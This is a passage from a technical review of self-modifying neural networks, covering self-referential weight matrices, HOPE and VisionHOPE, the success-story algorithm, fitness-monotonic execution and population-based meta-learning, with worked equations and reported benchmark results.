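In principle, an SRWM can learn, learn to learn, learn to learn to learn, and so on. A DeltaNet can do only the first of these during a run. Most of the 2022 paper's evidence about higher orders of learning therefore comes from comparing the two networks' performance. The gap was around zero for few-shot learning, about three points on Mini-ImageNet in the mixed stream, and within the noise on ProcGen. This gap is an imperfect measure because the networks also differ in size and layout.

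A cleaner test would freeze the blocks of the matrix that produce keys, queries and learning rates while letting the block that produces outputs keep changing. The 2022 paper has no such test, but it reports that all four learning rates stayed between 0.50 and 0.65 in the games, out of a possible range of 0 to 1. So the most direct control over how fast the matrix learns varied little, though its keys and queries may have changed more. These scores also could not distinguish the third order and above from the second. Irie and colleagues wrote that they would need new tasks that specifically measure the ability to self-improve.

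Partial self-reference may be enough for many tasks. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Modifying Networks*, Chalvidal, Serre and VanRullen (2022) built a network called MetODS whose weight changes depend on its current weights. At each time step, it multiplies its activations by the weights, adds an outer product of the activations to the weights, and repeats this several times. Its input includes rewards. But outer training sets the coefficients that determine how strongly each connection changes, and these stay fixed afterwards. With a single layer of this kind, MetODS learned from one trial, navigated unfamiliar mazes and performed adaptive motor control.

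### Putting memory of old tasks into the loss

If the outer loss determines which self-modifications are useful, a different loss should produce different ones. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber applied this idea to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose an old skill when it learns a new one, in *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023; journal version 2025). Their method, Automated Continual Learning (ACL), uses a self-referential weight matrix (SRWM) and changes only the outer loss.

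In training, the network reads labelled examples of a task A and then of a task B. Let $W_A$ be its weights after the first task and $W_{AB}$ its weights after both. The loss has three terms:

$$-\log p(y_A \mid x_A; W_A) \;-\; \log p(y_B \mid x_B; W_{AB}) \;-\; \log p(y_A \mid x_A; W_{AB})$$

Each term is small when the network gives a high probability to the correct label of a new test picture. The first term measures error on task A after the network has processed A, and the second measures error on task B after it has processed both tasks. The third measures error on task A again after the network has processed B, so it penalizes forgetting.

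Without the third term, accuracy on the first task fell to about 20%, the level of guessing, once the network had learned the second. The network retained the first task when the term was included. In the training curves of one run without the term, the network first learned how to learn Omniglot tasks, and its memory of them improved too. At around step 2,800 it became able to learn Mini-ImageNet tasks as well, and from then on it forgot the Omniglot ones. Methods that overwrite old knowledge are presumably easier for gradient descent to find than methods that protect it, and without the third term, training did not reward protecting it.

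ACL scored 84.3% on the hardest version of Split-MNIST, a standard test in which a network learns handwritten digits one pair at a time. In this version, the network must tell all ten digits apart at the end without having stored any earlier examples. ACL had never trained on MNIST digits, but it needed extra training with a five-task version of the loss to reach this score. The best earlier meta-learned method, GeMCL, scored 79.0%. Elastic weight consolidation, a hand-designed method that protects important weights, scored 19.8%, and Adam scored 19.7%. On an easier two-task version of the test, the original two-task ACL model scored 71.5%, well below GeMCL's 91.2%.

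ACL did much worse on harder images. Built on a pre-trained vision network, it scored 68.3% and 61.5% on cut-down versions of two benchmarks. Methods that learn prompts (small added inputs) for the same kind of network score 84–87% and 81–88% on the full versions, which are harder. ACL is also awkward to scale up, because each training sequence has to contain a complete course of learning, which becomes very long with many classes.

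ACL produced a learning procedure that beats hand-designed ones on Split-MNIST. The procedure itself was learned, but people wrote the requirement to remember earlier tasks into the training objective. When they left that requirement out, the network did not learn to remember those tasks through self-modification.

### HOPE: self-modification in language models

Self-referential networks stayed small because each update depends on the one before, which makes training slow, and because they had been tested only on pictures and simple games. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) addressed both problems. It describes a model and its training as a set of learning processes nested inside one another, each with its own data stream and update frequency. Its architecture, HOPE, combines a self-modifying part with a chain of more ordinary layers.

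The self-modifying part of HOPE starts with a content memory like DeltaNet's. The matrices that supply its keys, values and learning rates would normally stay fixed during the run, but here they are memories that change too. For each token (a word or piece of a word) $x_t$, they produce a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$, a learning rate $\eta_t$ and a retention factor $\alpha_t$, which sets how much old content survives. Each memory $M$ then computes its own target, $M(v_t)$, and moves its response to $k_t$ towards that target. This is close to the SRWM, where the matrix computes its target from a query it generated itself. HOPE uses the value instead of that query, and its memories are separate two-layer networks instead of blocks of one matrix.

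To speed up training, HOPE divides the text into chunks. It calculates all the keys, values and rates for a chunk from the memories as they stood at its start, so it can process the whole chunk in parallel. As a result, the learning rule can be up to one chunk out of date. The layers that follow, called a continuum memory system, update at different intervals. The outer loss is the error in predicting the next token, as is usual for language models, and gradient descent on it sets the starting state of every memory.

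Behrouz and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. HOPE averaged 58.0% on a set of language and common-sense tests. Titans, an earlier design whose memory learns during the run but whose projections stay fixed, averaged 56.8%. A standard transformer averaged 53.4% and DeltaNet 51.4%. The transformer was better at retrieving exact details from a text, scoring 67.3% on one such test, compared with 41.9% for HOPE.

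Their ablations come close to the test that was missing in 2022. They measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text, and accuracy on reasoning tests. The full model had a perplexity of 12.24 and an accuracy of 58.1%. Freezing the network that produces keys during a run raised perplexity to 13.77 and lowered accuracy to 56.9%. Freezing the network that produces values gave 13.90 and 55.1%. Removing the continuum memory system did less damage, giving 13.04 and 57.3%.

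This is better evidence for second-order learning than anything from 2022, because the rest of the architecture stayed the same. However, a key network that changes during the run also stores information about the text, so some of the gain may come from having more memory. The ablation table also gives only one figure per variant, with no indication of how much it would vary between training runs.

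HOPE's most striking results on continual learning come from tests in which new classes arrive over time. For these tests, Behrouz and colleagues took existing Llama 3 models and gave their layers different update frequencies, but left out the self-modifying part. The results therefore support memory that updates at several speeds, but they don't test self-reference. Behrouz and colleagues also say that catastrophic forgetting is not solved in general, since a network of limited capacity has to forget something to make room.

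### VisionHOPE and runaway updates

*VisionHOPE*, from September 2026, uses only the self-modifying part of HOPE. It cuts a picture into patches and reads them in four directions, updating its five memories as it goes. The memories here are plain matrices, or single rows for the learning rate and the retention factor, which makes their behaviour easier to analyse. At each patch, every memory changes by the same rule:

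$$M_t = M_{t-1}\big(\alpha_t I - \eta_t k_t k_t^\top - \eta_t (k_t - v_t)k_t^\top\big)$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The first two terms in the brackets keep part of the old memory and correct it at the current key. The third comes from the self-generated target. If the whole matrix in brackets can lengthen a vector, the memories may grow. Because the memories also produce the next value and learning rate, this growth can lead to further growth.

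A one-dimensional case shows how quickly this can happen. Let $k = 1$, $v = -1$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.7$. The bracket is $0.9 - 0.7 - 1.4 = -1.2$, so the memory flips sign and grows by 20%. If the bracket stayed the same over all 196 patches of a 14 by 14 picture, the memory would end up more than $10^{15}$ times its original size.

*VisionHOPE* limits the learning rate in two ways. The more important is a soft cap at about $\ell = (1-\alpha)/\lVert k - v\rVert$, which replaces the raw rate $\eta$ with

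$$\bar\eta = \ell\,\big(1 - e^{-\eta/\ell}\big)$$

In the example, $\ell = 0.1/2 = 0.05$. The soft cap reduces a raw rate of 0.7 to almost exactly 0.05 but barely changes a raw rate of 0.01, which becomes 0.009. With the rate at 0.05, the bracket is $0.9 - 0.05 - 0.1 = 0.75$, so the memory shrinks. The other limit, a hard cap of $2\alpha/\lVert k\rVert^2$, ensures that the first two terms together stretch nothing by more than a factor of $\alpha$. The soft cap keeps the third term below $1 - \alpha$, so the sum is less than 1 and no memory can grow beyond its starting size.

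Training without the soft cap broke down early, when numbers became too large for the computer to represent. The hard limit took effect in only 0.0044% of updates on the validation images, and removing it left accuracy unchanged.

The outer loss is ordinary image classification on ImageNet-1K, which has 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes. At three model sizes, *VisionHOPE* classified 84.1%, 85.2% and 85.6% of the test pictures correctly. H-ViT³, which also trains a small learner on each picture but with a mostly fixed rule, scored 84.0%, 84.9% and 85.5%. The advantage is small. When the models had to assign a class to every pixel, it was 1.4 points for the smallest model and 0.1 for the other two.

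In an ablation on a smaller model, freezing the four memories that govern learning, while the content memory kept changing, lowered accuracy from 82.3% to 81.7%. A network that changes how it learns within a picture is therefore 0.6 points more accurate than one that changes only what it stores. Chunking, which updates the governing memories after every row or column of patches instead of after every patch, made the network 2.86 times as fast and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

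Two features of the design may explain why the gain is modest. The network receives no labels or errors while it reads a picture, so it can't check whether a change to its learning was an improvement. The same bracket also multiplies all five memories, so at any point in a scan each equals its starting value times a single shared matrix, and the network can't revise its learning rate without revising everything else in the same way. The SRWM has more freedom because its four blocks have separate learning rates.

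### Why a network with enough memory can do the same

The modest gains from self-reference are consistent with a theoretical result from Kirsch and Schmidhuber, who showed that a network with fixed weights and enough memory can compute anything a self-referential network can.

A self-referential network turns its current variables $\phi_t$ and an input $x_t$ into an output and new variables. Write this as $(\phi_{t+1}, y_t) = g(\phi_t, x_t)$. A memory network has fixed weights $\theta$ and a changing memory $h_t$, and computes $(h_{t+1}, y_t) = f_\theta(h_t, x_t)$. The proof builds a memory network that emulates the self-referential one:

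1. Give the memory network at least as many memory cells as $\phi$ has variables, and store the starting values there, so that $h_0 = \phi_0$.
2. Choose fixed weights $\theta$ that make $f_\theta$ carry out the computation $g$ on whatever the memory contains. A large enough network can do this, at least to a close approximation.
3. If $h_t = \phi_t$ at some step, both networks receive the same input and perform the same computation. They therefore give the same output, and $h_{t+1} = \phi_{t+1}$. Since the two agree at the start, they agree at every later step.

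The small matrix worked by hand in the previous section had 12 weights. An emulator of it would hold those 12 numbers as activations and encode the four equations that update them in its own weights. The emulator's weights would never change, but it would still learn, and change how it learns, exactly as the original does. Conversely, a memory network is a self-referential network that copies some of its variables unchanged from each step to the next.

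Self-referential networks and memory networks can therefore represent the same functions, and both need something to choose their starting values, which are $\phi_0$ for the self-referential network and $\theta$ and $h_0$ for the memory network. If gradient descent chooses these values, self-reference makes no new behaviour possible. The difference between a weight and a memory cell is partly a matter of naming, since a self-referential weight matrix (SRWM) is already a memory network if we call the matrix its memory and the four equations its fixed part.

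Finite automata are simple machines with a fixed list of states. *Practical Computational Power of Linear Transformers and Their Recurrent and Self-Referential Extensions* points to work on automata that can rewrite their own transition rules as they run. The least restricted of these can compute anything a computer can, which no ordinary finite automaton can do. The rewritable rules provide memory beyond the current state, which is all the memory an ordinary automaton has. This isn't a counterexample to the equivalence between self-modifying and fixed systems, because that equivalence applies only when the fixed system already has enough memory.

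The proof also doesn't cover how hard it is to find the right weights. An SRWM with 128 inputs and 128 outputs has 49,664 weights. A recurrent network with one memory cell for each of these weights, and a connection from every cell to every other, would have about 2.5 billion connections. Gradient descent would have to find connection weights that implement the four update equations, which are built into the SRWM. Kirsch and Schmidhuber leave open that either kind of network may be easier to train, for instance because it has fewer connections, multiplies variables together or uses the same variable in several places.

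In experiments by Irie and colleagues, an LSTM eventually reached 46.6% accuracy on Mini-ImageNet with one example per class, almost the same as the SRWM's 47.0%. But the LSTM needed 1.2 million training steps and 7.5 million weights. At 600,000 steps, when the SRWM had finished training, the LSTM was still below 38%. With many settings, it never did better than chance. DeltaNet, which, like the SRWM, has a large memory of fast weights, did not have this trouble. This suggests that the SRWM's advantage comes mainly from that memory and less from self-reference.

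Self-referential networks beat DeltaNet more clearly on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. In experiments by Behrouz and colleagues, DeltaNet scored 0% at recognising strings made up of an even number of a's, while the SRWM and HOPE scored 100%. The LSTM also scored 100%, although its weights never change during a run. Unlike the SRWM and the LSTM, HOPE can also train in parallel.

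All of this assumes that an outer optimizer sets the starting values. Without one, nothing would set the fixed weights of a memory network to useful values, whereas a self-referential network can in principle change all of its starting values. Kirsch and Schmidhuber add that random fixed weights might be good enough if the rest of the network could still modify itself freely, but they did not test this. They argue that self-reference is useful when gradient descent does not optimize the starting values, and in that case something else has to determine which self-modifications are kept.

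## Keeping or undoing self-modifications by measured reward

A self-modifying learner that starts from random values will mostly damage itself. Few random changes improve a working system, and a bad change to how the learner modifies itself can spoil everything that follows. Two schemes use measured reward to limit this damage. The success-story algorithm (SSA), from the 1990s, tracks a single learner throughout its life and undoes changes that were not followed by faster reward. Fitness-monotonic execution (FME), from 2022, keeps many versions of a network and runs the better-performing ones for more time. Neither scheme uses gradient descent, and in both the learner can make all of its own changes.

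### A history of changes that can run backwards

Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, treat everything a learner does as one life that begins at time 0. Time includes both learning and acting, and it never resets, even when a new task begins. $R(t)$ is the total reward the learner has collected by time $t$.

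The learner's policy is the set of modifiable values, such as probabilities, that determine what it does next. Some of its actions change the policy, and it chooses these the same way as any other action. A learning procedure is therefore a sequence of actions. If the sequence changes how likely later learning actions are, the learner is learning to learn, without a separate level built for that purpose.

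Before each change, SSA saves the values it will replace on a stack, a list from which the most recent item is removed first. At intervals, it evaluates the learner and adds to the stack a checkpoint that records the time and the total reward so far. SSA can restore the policy as it was at a checkpoint by putting back the values saved above it.

An evaluation at time $t$ goes as follows:

1. Find the latest checkpoint, at time $t'$, and the one before it, at time $t''$. If there is only one checkpoint, use $t'' = 0$. If there are none, add one at time $t$ and stop.
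2. Compare the reward per unit of time since each of the two. If

$$\frac{R(t)-R(t')}{t-t'} > \frac{R(t)-R(t'')}{t-t''}$$

then keep all the changes, add a checkpoint at time $t$ and stop.

3. Otherwise, restore the policy as it was at $t'$, delete that checkpoint and go back to step 1.

When the evaluation ends, the surviving checkpoints $t_1 < t_2 < \ldots < t_V$ satisfy what Schmidhuber and colleagues call the success-story criterion:

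$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_1)}{t-t_1} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_2)}{t-t_2} < \ldots < \frac{R(t)-R(t_V)}{t-t_V}$$

Suppose a learner has collected a total reward of 50 by time 100. It has one checkpoint at time 40, when the total was 16, and another at time 80, when the total was 42.

| Measured since | Reward since then | Time since then | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of life | 50 | 100 | 0.5 |
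| Checkpoint at 40 | 34 | 60 | 0.567 |
| Checkpoint at 80 | 8 | 20 | 0.4 |

The rate since time 80 is lower than the rate since time 40, so SSA undoes every change made after time 80 and deletes that checkpoint. It then compares 0.567 with 0.5, keeps the changes made between times 40 and 80, and adds a checkpoint at time 100.

SSA compares only neighbouring checkpoints, but the whole chain of inequalities holds because the reward rate since $t''$ is a weighted average of the rate between $t''$ and $t'$ and the rate since $t'$. The rate since $t'$ exceeds that average exactly when it exceeds the rate between $t''$ and $t'$. So the test checks whether reward has come in faster since the latest checkpoint than in the interval just before it. In the example, the learner earned 0.4 per step up to time 40, 0.65 between 40 and 80, and 0.4 after 80, so the last interval fails the test. On a graph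 of total reward against time, a line through the surviving checkpoints gets steeper at each one.

The inequality is strict, so SSA also removes changes that leave the reward rate unchanged. A change that survives one evaluation can still be undone at a later one. If the learner in the example has a total reward of only 75 at time 200, its reward rate is 0.25 since time 100, 0.369 since time 40 and 0.375 since the start. SSA first undoes all changes made since time 100, then those made between times 40 and 80, which had passed the previous evaluation.

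The reward rate since a checkpoint includes all the reward that came after later changes. A change that brings no reward itself, but makes useful changes more likely, therefore gets credit for the reward they bring. This is how SSA can favour better ways of learning as well as better behaviour. But an early evaluation may remove such a change before its benefits arrive.

Schmidhuber and colleagues saw no good general way to choose when to evaluate, because nobody knows in advance how long the benefits of a self-modification will take to appear, so they let the policy influence the timing. One of the learner's instructions can end a series of self-modifications and postpone the evaluation until a certain number of further rewards have arrived. The learner can't change the reward or the test.

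The method's main weakness is that it has little evidence about each change. The learner has only one lifetime, so each checkpoint gets a single measurement, the reward rate since that checkpoint. A useless change may survive because the tasks got easier, and SSA may undo a good one because they got harder. Schmidhuber and colleagues accept this limitation and assume that changes that have survived so far will stay useful until the reward rates indicate otherwise.

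Schmidhuber's later design, the Gödel machine, sets a stricter standard by rewriting itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. *Goedel Machines* calls it theoretically much more powerful than SSA, which measures usefulness by experience and does not necessarily favour provably optimal changes. But Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes, and the system they present in *Darwin Gödel Machine* relies on measurement instead.

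### Half a million changes, two hundred kept

In the 1997 paper's main test of self-modification, the learner wrote programs using seven instructions. Four did arithmetic or copied numbers, one jumped back to the start of the program, and two controlled self-modification. The learner's policy consisted of separate probabilities for the contents of each of its 50 program cells. To act, the learner drew the contents of a few cells from these probabilities and executed the result. The policy could change only through the instruction *IncProb*, which raised one chosen probability by 15%. Since the learner drew *IncProb* from the same probabilities as everything else, it could also change how often it modified itself.

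The learner had to compute $x+y$, then $x+y-z$, and then the second, fourth and eighth powers of $x+y-z$, for random inputs. It received a reward of 1 when its answer was within 0.0001 of the correct value, and 0 otherwise. The harder functions were added gradually as its rate of reward improved.

After about 940 million instruction cycles, or roughly 100 million trials, the learner computed the eighth power almost perfectly. Its most probable program subtracted $y$ from $z$, subtracted the result from $x$, squared three times and jumped back to the start. The learner had modified itself about 500,000 times by then, and SSA had undone all but about 200 of these modifications.

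Early on, the learner used the *IncProb* instruction to make *IncProb* itself much more frequent. Near the end, when there was little left to learn, it made the instruction rarer again. The learner seems to have learned how much to learn, though Schmidhuber and colleagues found it difficult to determine how much it was using self-modification to get better at self-modification.

The paper estimates that random search would have needed about $10^{17}$ trials to find a program for the eighth power, a billion times as many as the learner needed. That comparison favors the method, because the random search starts with the hardest function while the learner worked its way up through easier ones. The paper also reports no run of this experiment without SSA, so there is no way to tell how much of the speed-up came from the task sequence, the self-modification or the undoing.

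A second experiment in the paper does isolate the effect of undoing modifications, but its learner did not write its own learning rule. The learner searched for short programs to lead it through a maze to a series of goals, each farther away than the last. Whenever a program worked, a fixed procedure made its instructions more probable in later searches. Over 40 rounds, with four goals at first and seven at the end, the learner needed 1.82 million steps without SSA and 873,000 with it, each at its best learning rate. At the end, 63 modifications were still in force with SSA and 996 without it.

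SSA also made the maze learner much less sensitive to its learning rate. With SSA, the learner solved every task at every rate tried, from 0.01 to 0.95, whereas without it the learner failed on many of the goals over large parts of that range.

The fifth goal shows why undoing changes helps. Its shortest solution pushed the probabilities so far towards one kind of program that the solution to the sixth goal became hard to find. During the long search without reward, the reward rate since the latest checkpoints dropped, so SSA undid some of the changes. This made jump instructions, which the sixth goal needed, likely again. In the first round that included this goal, SSA cut the search from 192,000 steps to 85,000.

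There is good evidence that undoing changes helps a learner whose learning rule is fixed. Undoing them probably matters more when the learner also changes its own rule, since bad changes can then lead to worse ones, but the paper doesn't measure this.

Schmidhuber and colleagues also summarize two experiments with several self-modifying agents. In one, two agents had to fetch keys and open doors for each other before either could reach a goal. At first they reached a goal only once every 300,000 cycles. Within 130,000 trials, the average trial became 60 times shorter (a mean of four simulations). Several variants of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, could not solve the task.

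In the other, three agents chased one another, each gaining a point for catching its prey and losing one when its predator caught it. Everyone's task became harder as the agents improved, but each agent's stack of surviving changes kept growing because it lost reward more and more slowly. SSA compares a learner only with its own past, so a learner with negative reward can still have a success story.

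If reward keeps falling whatever the learner does, the success-story algorithm (SSA) eventually undoes every self-modification. SSA doesn't guarantee that the learner will find the best policy, and the paper contains no prediction of how fast a learner will improve.

### Fitness-monotonic execution

Kirsch and Schmidhuber also used reward to sort self-modifications, but gave up the idea of a single life. FME keeps a growing collection of networks, which starts with one network with random weights, and repeats three steps:

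1. Pick a network from the collection, with better-scoring ones more likely.
2. Run it in the environment for 1,000 steps. The network receives observations and a feedback signal such as reward, and modifies its own weights as it goes.
3. Add the modified network to the collection. The original stays there too.

Each network is a stack of three self-referential layers with 32 hidden units. A layer with 32 inputs and 32 outputs has 3,200 weights. Nothing outside the network computes changes to these weights.

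A network's score is its average reward over its lifetime. A newly added network has not yet run in its final form, so its score comes from the run that produced it. If a network ruins itself in the last few of its 1,000 steps, it can still enter the collection with a good score. The damage lowers only the scores of versions produced by running that network again.

"Monotonic" means only that a higher score brings more running time, without specifying how much more. If the best network gets all of it, FME becomes a greedy search. Kirsch and Schmidhuber chose a scheme that can be less greedy. It divides the current range of scores into 100 equal buckets, keeps the 100 most recent networks in each (at most 10,000 in total), and samples from the higher-scoring buckets exponentially more often. The buckets prevent low-scoring networks from taking up most of the running time just because there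 are many of them.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber give the base of the exponential as $e^{20}$ but not the exponent, which determines how greedy the selection is. If the exponent rises from 0 for the lowest bucket to 1 for the highest, each bucket is about 1.22 times as likely to be chosen as the one below it. When every bucket is occupied, the top ten get about 87% of the runs, so weaker networks still run sometimes. If the exponent is the bucket's number, the top bucket is almost 500 million times as likely to be chosen as the next one, and FME hardly ever runs a network from any other bucket.

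Selection needs variety among the networks, and in FME this comes from chance. A self-referential layer calculates its update from its weights and its input, so the same network with the same inputs always changes in the same way. If nothing were random, running a network twice would add the same descendant twice. But the networks' actions are partly random, and the environment may be too, so two copies of a network soon receive different inputs and modify themselves differently. Kirsch and Schmidhuber also tried feeding the networks random noise as an extra input, but it did not help when the other two sources gave enough variety. Ordinary evolutionary search uses noise to change the weights directly, while in FME chance affects the network's inputs and the network's own weights determine the changes that follow.

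FME may also require a network to control all of its variables. Without gradient descent, any weights the network can't change would keep their random values. Selection couldn't improve them either, because every network in the collection descends from the same one and so has the same values for those weights.

The 2022 paper therefore calls memory networks "inadequate" for FME unless random fixed weights are good enough, which is untested.

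In the doctoral thesis *Automating AI Research*, Kirsch (2025) makes a weaker claim, calling fully self-referential networks "well suited" to the method. Kirsch also suggests starting from a memory network with fixed weights chosen so that its memory can express any behaviour, or from a large language model, which could in principle make all its changes in its context (the text it is processing).

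### Three small tests

The first test was a two-armed bandit, a choice between two slot-machine arms. One arm always gave a reward of 1 and the other always gave 0. After about 40 self-modifications and selections, FME found a network that always chose the arm with the reward. At 1,000 steps per run, this took about 40,000 pulls, while a person could find the better arm by trying each one once.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber compared FME with hill climbing, which used the same selection scheme but replaced the self-modifications with random noise on the weights. They tuned the size of the noise. On the bandit task, hill climbing did just as well as FME.

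The second test was CartPole, in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. The self-modifying networks improved faster than hill climbing, again with tuned noise. The best policy balanced the pole for about 100 steps, which is a clear improvement on random weights but far from solving the task, since the usual versions cap episodes at 200 or 500 steps.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber take the faster progress as a sign that FME selects good ways of self-modifying as well as good policies. There may also be a simpler explanation. A self-referential layer changes its weights in a coordinated way that depends on its inputs, while hill climbing adds independent noise to every weight. Coordinated changes might suit CartPole better from the first run, even if the layer never gets better at modifying itself.

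One could tell these explanations apart by resetting the parts that choose actions in early and late networks and measuring which networks recover faster. The 2022 paper has no such test, but *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar one on a different kind of system. A hyperagent is a program, built around a language model with fixed weights, that can edit all of its own code. One part solves tasks and another makes the edits. Zhang and colleagues evolved hyperagents on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, then moved them to grading solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems. The hyperagents remained good at producing better task-solving code, and nearly all of the benefit came from the part that makes the edits. This is much stronger evidence that a system has become better at improving itself than a steeper learning curve is.

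The third test of FME used a bandit whose good arm switched at random intervals, so no fixed choice could succeed for long. FME found networks that adapted by changing arms in response to the reward, but only when the networks received the reward as an input. FME used reward to select networks whether or not they received it as an input. If selection alone had been tracking the switches, the networks without that input would have adapted too, so the adaptation must have happened inside the network.

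This is the best evidence in the paper for learning to learn. The networks learned from reward during a run, using a procedure that was neither designed by a person nor found by gradient descent. But that procedure can be extremely simple. If the arms still give rewards of exactly 1 and 0, a network only has to repeat a choice that was rewarded and switch after one that wasn't, which takes one bit of memory. The result shows one level of learning emerging from selection. It gives no evidence that the networks also improved how they learn to learn, and Kirsch's heading for the figure in the thesis, "Learning to learn (to learn?)", puts a question mark on that further level.

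The published curves for the first two tests average five random starts. Five runs are enough to show a large difference in speed on one task, but not to establish how often the method fails. Hill climbing was also the only competitor, so there was no comparison with SSA, stronger evolutionary methods or standard reinforcement learning. There is also no proof that FME's selection must favour better learners, so the case for it rests on these tests.

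### One history or many branches

SSA keeps one policy and a list of old values, while FME may keep thousands of complete networks. This extra storage gives FME more freedom to explore. Kirsch and Schmidhuber point out that SSA must run sequentially, which makes poor use of modern parallel hardware and may slow exploration. FME can run many of its networks at once.

A collection also keeps more of what the search has found. When SSA undoes a change, it loses that version of the learner and would have to discover it again. In FME, the version stays available until newer networks replace it in its bucket, so a mediocre network can become the starting point for a good one much later.

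SSA is better than FME at giving credit for long-term effects. It credits a change with all the reward that follows, including reward from later changes that built on it. In FME, a network's score doesn't rise when its descendants do well, so a network that performs badly but is very good at improving itself gets little running time in which to do so.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that edit their own code, keeps an archive of past agents. When selecting parents, it favours agents that score well and have few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance of selection. This gives neglected branches more opportunities, but each agent is still scored only on its own performance. A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, instead guides its search by a measure of an agent's whole clade, which is the agent and its descendants. This resembles how the success-story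 algorithm (SSA) assigns credit, but on a branching tree.

Some experimental evidence favours archives. With an archive, the Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, from 20.0% to 50.0% in 80 iterations. Zhang and colleagues found that a version without an archive, which always built on the most recent agent, did worse. The difference was larger with hyperagents, where the version without an archive made little or no progress.

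These results don't settle whether an archive is better than SSA. The versions without an archive kept building on the latest agent even when it was worse than the one before, whereas SSA would have gone back to the earlier one. The experiments show that an archive works better than a single sequence of changes that are never undone, but nobody seems to have compared it with a single sequence in which changes can be undone.

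One recent system suggests that a single history of self-modifications can work if the changes are checked. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that works on tasks during the day and edits its own weights at night. In one case, the agent found that replies beginning in a certain way often ran past the length limit. It made a small outer-product change to one layer, the same form of update that self-referential layers use, and such replies became rarer. Each night, the agent confirms its changes with one more run on 256 tasks, and the paper credits this check with producing self-improvement "without collapse". SSA would instead have let the agent keep working and judged the change by the reward that followed. A separate test takes extra time, but its result depends less on whether the next day's tasks happen to be easy.

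Neither of the original schemes has been developed much further since publication. *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* (Schmidhuber, 2011) still described SSA as "waiting to be re-discovered". In the thesis, last revised in December 2025, Kirsch reports the same three tests of FME and calls the evaluation "still minimalistic". The thesis also reports that the system "converges to a fixed solution", which Kirsch considers unsurprising in such simple environments. No larger test or independent replication seems to have followed.

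*Promptbreeder* (2023) notes that it is unclear how to scale methods that directly modify weights, including FME, to modern language models. If FME kept 10,000 copies of a model with 1.3 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, they would take up 26 terabytes.

The more basic difficulty is that each run gives FME little information. A run of 1,000 steps yields one score for the whole network, whereas gradient descent calculates a direction of improvement for every weight. The networks can learn to make better use of the reward they receive during the run, but they start with random weights and so can't do this at first. *Promptbreeder* avoids the problem by evolving the text of a language model's instructions without changing its weights. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagents likewise edit the code around a model with fixed weights. In these systems, a model already trained by gradient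 descent proposes the changes, so the search doesn't have to start from random self-modification.

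## When selection in a population favours the ability to learn

Neither a network in FME nor a version in ordinary evolutionary search gets credit for what its descendants achieve. Selection on present score can still favour a trait that helps only descendants, because they inherit the trait and then undergo selection themselves. Frans and Witkowski (2021), in *Population-Based Evolution Optimizes a Meta-Learning Objective*, give the example of two genomes, Red and Blue, where a genome is everything a version passes on to its offspring. Red scores higher, but half of its offspring die of harmful mutations. If both stay in the population, Blue's descendants gradually outnumber Red's, unless Red's higher score brings it at least twice as many offspring.

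Evolvability is the tendency of a system's descendants to improve or adapt through further change. Frans and Witkowski measure it as the expected score of a genome's descendants after some number of generations. This matches the usual goal of meta-learning, which is performance after some number of learning steps, if each round of mutation and selection counts as a step. A population whose evolvability keeps rising is therefore learning to learn, without a separate outer loop. They claim that evolvability rises naturally in large populations when the scores of genomes change over time.

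### A genome of two numbers

Their method, Population-Based Meta Learning, keeps many lineages alive at once. In the simplest test, a genome consists of two numbers, $X$ and $R$. The score is just $X$, while $R$ sets the size of mutations:

$$X' = X + \varepsilon_1 \cdot 1.05^{R}, \qquad R' = R + \varepsilon_2$$

Here $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A typical change in $X$ is about 1 when $R = 0$ and about 11 when $R = 50$. A genome's $R$ affects its offspring but not its own score.

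Frans and Witkowski compared three kinds of selection, each with 1,000 offspring per generation. In the population-based version, every genome has a share of the population. The share shrinks each generation, faster for genomes with lower scores, and a genome disappears once its share falls below one in a thousand. In the greedy version, only the best genome survives and produces all 1,000 offspring. The third version treats all genomes as equally good, so any trend in it is due to chance.

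$R$ rose steadily in the population-based version and showed no clear trend in the other two. Greedy selection scored higher at first, but the population-based version overtook it as its mutations grew.

Greedy selection can't favour a larger $R$ because all the candidates are siblings, and the same parental $R$ set the size of their changes in $X$. Their own values of $R$ differ, but these would affect $X$ only in the next generation, after 999 of the 1,000 have been discarded. The best of 1,000 random draws lies about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the greedy version gains about 3.2 per generation while $R$ is near 0, and this rate changes only by chance. When many lineages survive, a genome with a mediocre $X$ and a large $R$ can last long enough to produce offspring that have a much higher $X$ and inherit the large $R$.

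### Moving and static targets

Large mutations are unusually safe in the two-number world, since $X$ has no upper limit and no value of $X$ is a dead end. Frans and Witkowski also ran a second test, in which most mutations can fail. They placed small squares at regular distances on a 256 by 256 grid. Positions inside a square score between 0.3 and 1, and all others score 0. Each genome contains a position and 16 other numbers. Softmax turns those 16 numbers into probabilities for 16 distances at which an offspring may land, in a random direction. Every ten generations, Frans and Witkowski shuffled the scores among the squares without moving the squares.

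With many surviving lineages, the genomes evolved to put much of the probability on not moving and some on jumps of 9 to 10 units, the distance to the neighbouring squares. Their mutations had therefore adapted to the layout of the grid. With one survivor per generation, the jump distances drifted and did not match the spacing of the squares.

As a control, Frans and Witkowski ran the population-based version with scores that never changed. Selection again acted on mutation size, but in the opposite direction, favouring genomes that mutated as little as possible. It still favoured whatever was good for descendants, and once a lineage has settled on one of the best squares, a jump can only make its offspring worse.

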